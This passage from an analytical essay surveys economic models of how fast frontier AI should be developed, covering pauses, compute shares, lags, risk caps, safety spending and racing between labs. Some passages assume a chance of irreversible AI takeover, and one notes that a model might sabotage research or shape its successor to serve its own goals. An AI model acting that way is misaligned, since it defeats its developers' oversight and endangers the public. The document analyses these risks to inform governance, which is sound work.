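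Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that slowing down can appeal to people who care mostly about the near future. If the hazard is about to rise, delay keeps the next few decades safer even though it increases the total risk. Bostrom's models often give the opposite result because they include the medical benefits of superintelligence, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model leaves out.

### Will richer societies buy enough safety?

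The simple model gives no reason to expect the perils to end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore let a planner give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. If technology could support consumption A, society chooses the fraction x that it actually consumes. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant. Since α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. The condition β > α means that society can more than undo this by spending its gains on safety.

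For example, let α be 1 and β be 2, and suppose technology doubles. If people consume the same fraction as before, the hazard doubles too. If they keep their consumption at its old level, the fraction they consume, x, halves and so does the hazard. They can also consume 41 percent more while keeping the hazard constant. A society that cares less and less about extra consumption will move towards safety as it grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the planner reduces the hazard so fast that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely, even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

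Faster growth also helps because people who expect a better future have more to lose, so they accept stricter safety policy before they become richer.

These results depend on someone making good decisions for society as a whole. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of the 2019 draft objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that the worst risks come from technology, not from consumption as Aschenbrenner had assumed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids Thorstad's criticism because technology raises the hazard in it. The newer model still assumes a single planner, so it doesn't address rivalry between countries.

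Wealth may also arrive too late to help with AI. Gan uses an AI Futures Project estimate that, at full speed, AI would take about 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outdoing top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Even if the economy grew by 10 percent a year, people would be only about 15 percent richer by the end of that period. This would make them only slightly more willing to pay for safety, and governments would still have to turn that willingness into rules and working technology. The wealth effect is plausible over a century of growth but offers little protection during a transition that takes months.

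### Growth in general and progress in AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are careful to limit their first result to an acceleration of everything that affects the hazard. Speeding up one technology while the others keep their old pace can have the opposite effect. In their counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so that the hazard is

δ = A / (1 + t)².

If technology stays constant at A = 1, the total hazard is 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance is 86 percent. If technology grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Holding technology constant is the safest choice here because the safety measures keep improving anyway.

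Frontier AI resembles this example to the extent that treaties, laws and some safety experiments take a fixed amount of time. It does so only partly, because more capable AI could also speed up safety research. Speeding up frontier AI is also very different from speeding up the whole economy, because protective technologies and institutions could improve while AI companies slow down. Someone who fully accepts the growth argument can therefore still support slowing only frontier AI.

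### When each advance is dangerous

The economists call step hazard "transition risk". A reader of the 2019 draft was thinking of this risk when he suggested, in the same online discussion, that stopping growth for 1,000 years might reduce the hazard almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technology.

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the yearly transition hazard as

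δ = (dA/dt)^ζ f(A, x),

where f depends on the technology and on safety policy. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so speed makes no direct difference. If ζ is greater than 1, advances are riskier when people make them close together.

Suppose a stretch of AI progress takes five years at full speed, and safety policy stays the same throughout. The transition hazard is 10 percent a year, and the state hazard from everything else is 0.1 percent a year. These numbers are invented.

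| Speed | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe if ζ = 1 | Chance of catastrophe if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 years | 40% | 40% |
| One half | 10 years | 40% | 23% |
| One tenth | 50 years | 42% | 10% |
| One twentieth | 100 years | 45% | 12% |

If ζ is 1, slowing down adds state hazard without reducing transition risk. If ζ is 2, the safest speed is a tenth of full speed. At that speed, the yearly hazard from advances is 0.1 percent, equal to the state hazard, and going slower would add more state hazard than it removed in transition risk.

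In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about the paper, this rate can be finite when faster experimentation raises the hazard more than proportionally, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. The blogger's conclusion that the answer to danger is to go faster doesn't follow, because the safest speed in the last column of the table is positive but 90 percent slower than full speed.

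Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It would exceed 1 if companies trained new systems before they understood the old ones, which seems likely in a fast race. People who expect growth could still offset this by spending more on safety now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this response, if it happens, makes speed safer under a wider range of conditions. They also say that acceleration can increase risk when policy fails badly enough or when speed is itself dangerous, and both are serious possibilities with frontier AI.

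### How long to run a dangerous technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier work for assuming that the world is perfectly safe if technology stops. The best-known example is Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, journal version 2024). Jones assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year people use it, and that each of those years carries a probability δ of human extinction. People choose how long to run the AI, then keep their new standard of living forever and face no further danger from it.

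Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. With 10 percent growth, people should refuse to run the AI at all if the yearly risk is above about 1.7 percent.

Below that level, they run the AI until they have become rich enough that another year of life is worth too much to gamble. How long this takes depends on how quickly they tire of extra consumption. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being. With a higher γ, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. Jones gives these results for a risk of 1 percent a year:

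| γ | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, all three groups stop immediately. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", so the table isn't a guide to how long to run AI. But it shows that the decision depends heavily on the risk estimate and on γ, so people with different values of γ can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to stop.

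If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth doesn't justify a large risk of death. On Jones's numbers, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so someone offered infinite consumption should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of dying.

The risk a person would accept also depends on income. If γ is 2, a person who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only about 0.8 percent. Poor people could therefore reasonably want AI sooner than rich people do, so a slowdown chosen by rich countries may harm poorer ones in a way that the average doesn't show.

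Longer lives change the result much more than higher consumption does. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both concern years of life, and people don't tire of extra years the way they tire of extra goods. Suppose AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to half a percent and changes nothing else. Life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, so someone who wants to live as long as possible would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction. Someone who discounts the future by 1 percent a year would still accept a 25 percent risk. Bostrom's figures are so high for the same reason. Anyone who argues for speed on these grounds needs to show that slower or narrower AI couldn't deliver much of the same medicine.

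Jones's model supports running AI for a few years and then stopping, which is a form of hold, if γ is at least 2, the yearly risk δ is about 1 percent and AI doesn't extend life much. It supports going faster if γ is close to 1 or the health gains are large, and stopping immediately if the risk is above the first threshold and there are no health gains. The model doesn't cover a hold in which researchers make AI safer before people resume running it, because δ never changes.

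Safety research would matter a great deal if it could lower δ, the yearly risk. With γ at 2, halving that risk from 2 to 1 percent lets people run AI for 4.5 years instead of not at all, and halving it again lets them run it for 11 years. The total risk they accept rises from zero to 4 percent and then 5 percent, because they use AI for longer when it is safer. In this model, people take most of the benefit of research as higher consumption. A government that wanted the research to reduce total risk would also have to limit how much companies sped up in response.

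The model also links growth to danger more closely than they are linked in frontier AI. Companies could stop training stronger AI systems and still help the economy grow by getting existing ones into wider use. If half of the 10 percent growth would continue during a pause, developing stronger systems would add only 5 percentage points, and people should stop at a yearly risk of about 0.8 percent instead of 1.7 percent.

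### How much to spend on protection

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, turns from how long to run AI to how much to pay for making it safer. He starts with the value that American policymakers put on a life, around $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person,

which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this comes to $5,000 per person per year, or about 5 percent of GDP. The calculation counts only the lives of people who already exist.

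That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. If spending could remove only a tenth of it, the limit would be about 0.5 percent of GDP a year. Jones's full model accounts for how effective the spending is, and he finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026), which adds that the optimal amount exceeds 20 percent of GDP in some scenarios. The average across his simulations is 8 percent, according to the newspaper DT Next.

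The range is wide because the inputs are uncertain. In the investment newsletter piece *preventing the terminator scenario*, Klement describes several of Jones's variations. If the risk over the next decade is half the main estimate, the best level of safety spending is 8.3 percent of GDP. If spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half, it is 5.9 percent. If people also value future generations, it rises to 29.5 percent. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) likewise conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety and alignment research.

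The case for spending more than companies and governments spend now is strong, because it holds under quite different assumptions and doesn't depend on caring about the distant future. The exact share is much less certain. A model can give a best budget of hundreds of billions of dollars without showing that there are enough good researchers or useful projects to spend it on. Jones also assumes how much risk the money removes, which nobody has established.

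Jones's figures also support slowing down. He compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect spent about 4 percent of GDP, by accepting reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. A pause in AI that removed one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth up to $100,000 per person in lost output, the same as research that reduced the risk by that amount.

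But people were already dying of Covid when governments acted. An AI catastrophe may come with much less warning, and companies that profit from AI have reasons to play down the danger. Society may therefore pay far less to prevent a catastrophe than it would if it understood the risk.

### Slowing down in order to learn

Another reason to go slowly is that people don't yet know how harmful a technology will be. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study how quickly society should adopt a technology while still learning about its risks. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because a disaster would do more harm.

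The argument depends on harm being hard to undo. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 1 a year but has a 4 percent chance of being harmful, and people can find out whether it is harmful by observing it for a year before using it. Waiting that year means giving up 0.96 in expected benefits. If the harm would be permanent and amount to a loss of 50, waiting avoids an expected loss of 2 and is worthwhile. If people could withdraw the technology after losing only 1, waiting would avoid an expected loss of just 0.04, and it would be better to start using the technology immediately.

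This supports releasing AI systems slowly more directly than it supports slowing the development of more capable ones. Gradual adoption wouldn't prevent a company from losing control of a system it is still testing internally. Observation also helps only if it reveals the danger, and people may learn little from watching today's systems if the worst behaviour appears only in more capable ones.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people can learn about a technology by waiting for side effects to appear or by seeing what happens as a company scales it up. Waiting delays the benefits, while scaling up is risky because nobody in the model can scale the technology back down.

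An adaptive speed limit is one proposed way to regulate a company that may know more than the regulator and is more willing to gamble. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows then. That becomes the cap, which moves as new information arrives. The company may scale more slowly without penalty, but it may not exceed the cap.

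A cap is enough because the company has less to lose than society does, so it will accept more risk. Suppose society would gain 10 from a technology if it is safe and lose 10 if it isn't, while the company would gain 10 or lose only 2. Society should go ahead only if the chance of safety is above one half, but the company would go ahead at anything above one sixth. If the company holds back, it must have learned something bad enough that society would want to hold back too. The regulator therefore only has to stop the company from going too fast, and it can do that without knowing what the company has learned.

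Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other kind of rule, including a tax, gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences of this kind. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only such rule that the regulator will never have reason to abandon. This matters for AI because companies may expect a government to give way once stopping becomes expensive. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation.

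An adaptive speed limit can include a hold, in which the regulator lets AI reach a level where researchers can learn from it, keeps the cap there, and raises it only if the findings are favorable. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to let the technology change from dangerous to safe over time, as safety research or new institutions take effect. They assume that this change never gets easier as the technology scales up and may get harder, which strengthens the case for slowing early. Bostrom expects nearly the opposite, that safety research will become much more productive once AGI exists. If he is right, the best cap would rise quickly to the level of AGI and then stay flat for a while.

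Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof concerns the form of the rule, and a speed limit could still be too high to slow anyone down. In June 2026, before the company pauses of that summer, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They left open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. To set a cap that also gives safety researchers more time, a regulator would need to know how fast their work reduces the danger at each level of capability.

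## Models of pacing when nobody knows how productive safety research is

A government that wants to limit the speed of AI development now would have to write the rules without knowing how much safety research reduces the danger. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively proposed four kinds of rule after about a week of work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has since modelled what such rules could achieve if safety research reduces the danger less than people hope.

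### The four options

A frontier company divides its compute (its chips and data centres) among serving customers, building stronger models and making models safer. The simplest option is to **pause** improvements to frontier models temporarily and use all compute to serve customers. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap. Companies might stockpile training data for later, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

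**Minimum compute shares** would let some development continue. In the group's example, companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for building stronger models. Most research mixes safety with capability, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart, so the rule requires companies to publish what they do with the safety compute. A company that used it for capability research would then fund work that its competitors could also use. But companies might keep their best code out of the safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the arrangement works.

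The third option is a **lag**, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows progress most when AI is improving fastest, and it delays when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and companies could exploit any exceptions for safety work. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post added that capabilities could build up without real-world feedback on alignment, and that "the end of training" is hard to define.

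Finally, a government could set a **cap on assessed risk**. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group thinks this would be the best rule if governments could carry it out well. A company could keep advancing when it had good evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs or to withdraw a model that misbehaved. But the estimates are subjective, companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to pay for long-term alignment research.

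The group would start with the pause, then move to either the compute shares or the lag, and introduce the risk cap once competent assessors exist. IFP similarly proposes that once automated AI research passes a risk threshold, companies move resources out of it and into, for example, getting existing AI more widely used.

The AI Futures Project says the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. One reader of its post replied that no existing statute clearly gives the government this power, and that a new law, with an agency to enforce it, would realistically take four to six years. Another pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, but a law passed only once there is an emergency may come after the months in which a slowdown would have helped most. Other readers noted that auditors currently have access only because companies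 allow it, so a company could withdraw it just when an audit would force it to slow down.

### The judgments behind the numbers

The AI Futures Project illustrates its proposals with an example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With a risk cap, the chance falls to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The figures are only illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

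It also says that a 40 percent probability allows each of three leading companies a hazard of about 1 percent a month. That probability corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 per company, which each company would reach in 17 months at that rate. If the slowdown stretched the takeoff period to 30 months, each company would have to average about 0.6 percent a month to stay within the same total.

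How long the United States could slow down depends on China. The group puts the US lead at four to eight months, but it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. A US slowdown would also slow China, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. American companies also can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so if they rush to build superhuman AI, China might have it soon afterwards. The group estimates that the United States could delay by about a year on its own, and by years or perhaps decades with an international agreement.

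The group would rather spend this time late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with alignment and governance. It objects to fixed compute shares mainly because they add most of their delay early, at low capability. But it says more time at low capability might be better if companies can't prevent theft, because thieves would have less to steal.

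All the group's members would start aggressive pacing by the time AI fully automates coding, a milestone they call the Automated Coder. Their median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting immediately is clearly good, while others are neutral or only mildly in favour.

### A model with three uses of compute

Gan's model covers the takeoff period and takes most of its key numbers from this example, so its results show what the group's judgments imply and are not forecasts. The working paper is dated November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude for the algebra and simulation code, then checked the output.

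At full speed, a lab spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is total compute, x is the share used for capability research, and φ(F) measures how much the lab's own models speed up the work. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the speed. But φ rises tenfold over the period, so progress is slow for a year and then very fast. The lab covers the second half of the capability range in the last three months.

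Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model. The hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term in the brackets is the state hazard and the second is the step hazard. Each time S grows by 0.69, both hazards halve.

Knowledge grows each month by

a × 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)],

where s is the share of compute used for safety research and a is its unknown productivity. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns something just by watching its deployed models. The rest has diminishing returns. If the lab moves all its compute into safety, it uses 20 times as much as usual but learns only 2.74 times as fast.

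The 0.086 figure matters most, and nobody measured it. Gan derives it by treating the group's risk cap as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. For such a pause to reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The group never described its risk cap as an early pause and would prefer to slow down late. Gan calls treating it as one a modelling assumption, and defines a = 1 as the "fitted" productivity, so a = 0.5 means research is half as productive.

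### When a government can't keep both promises

A pacing rule limits both the monthly hazard, which concerns the public, and the delay to development, which concerns people worried about China. Gan caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Each level of capability must also arrive no more than 12 months after its full-speed date, because a rival could overtake the leader at any level.

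Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve this hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, 18 from the full-speed takeoff period and 12 from the permitted delay.

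If research is less productive, the halvings take longer. At half the fitted productivity, the lab would need more than 34 months. The two promises become incompatible when productivity falls below

17.2 / 30 = 0.57

of the fitted value. The lab can't get round this by pausing at a cleverer moment or doing its research in a different order. The government would have to loosen one of the promises, or someone would have to find better safety methods or a less dangerous design for the final model.

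Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because it assumes that the lab spends all its compute on safety for 30 months and still develops the final model.

### Learn, then replay

Gan finds that a fixed-length hold at an intermediate level comes close to this limit. The lab stops at the Automated Coder for a year and puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the original full-speed development path a year late.

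The later development takes a smaller share of the lab's compute because compute keeps growing during the hold. The lab's compute quadruples in a year, so what was 50 percent of the total becomes 12.5 percent. The lab can then develop AI as fast as it originally would have and still have 87.5 percent of its compute left. If all of that goes to safety research, both promises hold under this policy at any productivity above 0.69. No policy can meet both below 0.57, and nobody knows whether one can between 0.57 and 0.69.

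At a productivity of 0.69, the lab builds 1.96 units of knowledge during the year of learning and 2.78 during the 18 months of development, for a total of 4.74. It needs 4.05 units for the 5.8 halvings. It needs the other 0.69 for one more halving, because the last advances add as much hazard as operating the final model.

The chance of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If research productivity equals the fitted value, the chance is 2 percent.

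Under this policy, customers receive nothing for 30 months. Over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value, because the services they get after month 30 are much larger and better. A company with no revenue for two and a half years would find the policy more costly than that percentage suggests.

Better evidence about how productive safety research is reduces the services customers lose under the policy. If a government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the lab could learn for 7.5 months and then give 39 percent of its compute to customers, 40 percent to safety research and 21 percent to capability research. Customers would lose about 4 percent of their services over five years, but still half of those in the first two years. The risk would be 8 percent.

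These results also depend on early knowledge staying useful. If half of it stops working as AI gets more capable, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, which is above the fitted value. This is a serious weakness, because it is quite possible that methods developed on an Automated Coder will partly fail on much stronger systems.

### When to pause

In Gan's model, a month of delay is worth taking if

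(knowledge gained in the month) × (hazard still ahead) > (hazard of standing still).

At the start of the takeoff period, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the right side is 0.002. A month's delay therefore reduces the total hazard by about 0.117. Later, less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the existing model is more dangerous to operate. By month 15.9, another month of delay at the usual safety share does more harm than good.

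This is nearly the opposite of the AI Futures Project's advice to slow down late. To see what would justify waiting, Gan inserts a 12-month pause at different dates, moves the compute used for capabilities into safety research during the pause, and varies the assumptions about that research. Without the pause, the risk is 75 percent in every row.

| Safety research on stronger models | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts immediately | Risk at the best start |
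|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as before | All | Immediately | 15% | 15% |
| Up to three times as productive | All | Immediately | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as before | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Up to three times as productive | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, it lowers the risk by just 3 percentage points. Month 9.2 is still early, because the lab has covered only about 18 percent of the capability range by then.

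Bostrom expects a larger jump in productivity once researchers can study the real system, which would favour a later pause. Gan also counts danger only until top-expert-dominating AI arrives. If danger continues afterwards, knowledge gained late is more useful because it can help reduce that danger too. The group's advice could therefore be right if productivity jumps late or danger continues, but the last months being the most dangerous isn't enough to justify it.

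A pause can also start too late, because research done during it can't undo danger that people have already faced. At full speed the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13.1, so a pause that starts after that can't keep the promise to stay below it. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month and the assumptions in the last row of the table, only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 keeps both promises. If it starts earlier, a year of research produces too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the hazard has already passed the ceiling. At the original ceiling no start date works, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months and the deadline allows only 12.

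Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, because the lab resumes with more compute and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. If the pause starts in month 15 instead, it raises the risk by about 8 points, because the lab spends the year operating a more dangerous model.

The early pause helps because it creates an overhang, which most people regard as a danger. The overhang is a benefit here because Gan assumes that a faster advance carries no more total step hazard than a slower one, the case that Trammell and Aschenbrenner write as ζ = 1. If faster advances are disproportionately dangerous, the benefit could disappear or become a harm. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives a reason to worry about this. It argues that chips and unused algorithms would pile up during a long pause,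 so a single project that broke the rules could reach superintelligence within a week.

### Fixed shares compared with a risk ceiling

A rule that fixes compute shares also fixes when AI reaches each capability level, so the risk depends on how productive safety research is. Under a risk ceiling, the length of the delay depends on that productivity instead. Gan's ceiling delays development by 25 months if research is half as productive as the fitted value, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that expected to use a year of its lead over China would have to abandon the ceiling or let China catch up.

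The next table shows how many percentage points each rule cuts from a 75 percent risk. Every rule except the safety minimum delays development by up to a year. The safety minimum takes compute from customers and causes no delay. The compute shares in the first column are about 67 percent for customers, 25 for safety and 8 for capability research, close to the AI Futures Project's example. The lag in the original scenario has to be 21 months to use the full year of delay, so a nine-month lag would reduce the risk by less.

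| Safety research | Compute shares | Pause with safety research | Pause, compute to customers | Risk ceiling | Lag | Safety minimum, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 59 | 55 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 29 |
| Half as productive | 35 | 35 | 8 | −21 | −6 | 15 |
| Three times as productive by the end | 63 | 55 | 13 | 65 | 19 | 36 |
| Half of early knowledge lost | 47 | 42 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 21 |
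| More productive as compute grows | 71 | 68 | 17 | 74 | 36 | 44 |
| As fitted, but danger continues after the takeoff period | 64 | 56 | 12 | 52 | 30 | 33 |

A negative number means that the rule makes catastrophe more likely.

In the first row, a pause removes 55 points if the lab spends the freed compute on safety, but only 12 if it gives that compute to customers. Extra safety research without delay removes 29, so the pause with safety research removes more than the other two rules combined. The rules involve different amounts of research, so the comparison isn't exact, but slowing down and funding safety research clearly work better together in this model.

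*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by Gan (2026), looks more closely at safety research without delaying AI development. If customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive during the takeoff period, and the extra safety work is concentrated early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. This is a large improvement for a policy that gives up none of the lead over China. Taking the compute from capability research instead could sacrifice less value if customers couldn't make full use of the compute that the lab frees when development ends.

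The risk ceiling does badly in the first row mostly because the lab continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling in month 13.1, and only then slows down and moves compute into safety. By then, most of the chance to build up knowledge with little sacrifice has gone, and the risk is still 64.5 percent. Under the same ceiling, the cheaper version of learn-then-replay leaves a risk of 8 percent with only 7.5 months of delay, although it takes all of the customers' compute during those months. So a government that adopts a risk cap should also require safety research from the beginning. The AI Futures Project already recommends trying out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

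The negative numbers need some care because Gan's table keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent even when safety research is weaker, which assumes that the models in those rows are less dangerous. If the models stay equally dangerous and research is half as productive, the full-speed risk is 93.5 percent, and the original ceiling reduces it to 88.1 percent. The ceiling still causes a delay of almost 33 months, which exceeds the deadline.

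Compute shares can also backfire, but only if safety research is almost useless. If the research achieves nothing, they raise the risk by about 5 points, because the lab spends longer at every level without learning anything. In the same case, the lag raises the risk by about 17 points, because it adds time late in the period, when models are most dangerous to operate. A safety minimum with no delay does not change the risk.

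Gan also tests one fixed split of compute, with 50 percent for safety, 8 percent for capability research and 42 percent for customers. This split reduces the risk under all ten of the paper's assumptions about safety research and uses at most 11.5 months of lead. Customers lose up to 45 percent of their services over two years and about 5 percent over five. Gan doesn't claim this split is the best possible, but it looks more dependable than a risk ceiling alone for a government that doesn't know how productive safety research is.

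### If the danger is smaller

Many people would reject a starting risk of 75 percent, and the estimates in the forecasts and surveys that Gan cites range from 5 to 25 percent. Gan reruns the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent. In each case, keeping both promises requires the same productivity as before, at least 0.57 for any policy and at least 0.69 for learn-then-replay.

This happens because Gan tightens the ceiling as the risk falls, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018, so the final model's hazard is always 57 times the ceiling. The reruns show that the arithmetic also applies to people who think AI is less dangerous, provided they want proportionally more safety. They don't show that a given level of safety is equally hard to reach whatever the starting risk. If the starting risk is 25 percent and the ceiling stays at 0.0492, the final hazard is only about 12 times the ceiling.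 By the same formula, the lab would then need at least 10.5 months of research instead of 17.2, and the promises would be incompatible only if productivity were below about 0.35.

A slower takeoff changes how much service customers lose more than it changes the feasibility of learn-then-replay. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, learn-then-replay works at a productivity of 0.59 instead of 0.69, but customers lose 43 percent of their five-year services because they have to wait four years.

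### Compliance, chips and rivals

Gan assumes that the lab obeys the rule and that the government can measure the hazard. The compute shares are probably easier to enforce than a limit on the hazard, because an auditor can check how much of a company's compute serves customers. Nobody can reliably tell a monthly risk of 1 percent from one of 3 percent, and a company close to the limit would have an incentive to argue for the lower number.

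The model also assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the rule. A company allowed to use only a small share of its compute for capability research could buy more chips to get its speed back. To make up for a cut from 50 to 7.7 percent, it would need 6.5 times as much compute, which is 16 months of growth at the usual rate. Under learn-then-replay, by contrast, a company without customers might not be able to pay for new chips at all. If its compute stopped growing when the hold began, six months after development resumed it would need all its chips to keep to the old schedule, and after that it would fall behind.

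*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan (2026), applies the model to three competing labs. They get through the takeoff period in 18 months when they race and 69 months when they follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way.

In the main model, China is only a 12-month deadline. It doesn't react to what the United States does or create any danger of its own. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) adds a rival country that keeps racing and might cause a catastrophe. With this rival, a risk ceiling or a lag on research models lowers the leader's own risk but raises the risk to the world, because both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high capability. Minimum compute shares instead spread the delay over the whole period.

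## Models of races between rivals

Real rivals respond to what the leader does. They may cut corners to keep up, or slow down once they see that others have. The worst case for anyone who wants to slow down is a rival that keeps racing regardless. Rivals' responses matter for all three pathways because competition can use up the time that a slowdown provides, draw compute away from safety research, and end a pause at an intermediate capability as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating.

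### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. If it doesn't, every team gets nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

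Suppose two teams can see each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The rival can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival therefore stays behind only if

s ≤ Δ / e.

A leader with a lead of 0.3 can maintain a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is at its maximum of 1, or 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

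If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or 1 if that is smaller. These rules give the following average risks of disaster when all capabilities between 0 and μ are equally likely:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Risk if capabilities are unknown | Risk if everyone can see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
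| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners in deciding who wins. The risk also rises when teams have more information about where they stand, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Teams that can see a close rival cut safety almost to nothing, and they would have less reason to if they didn't know their position.

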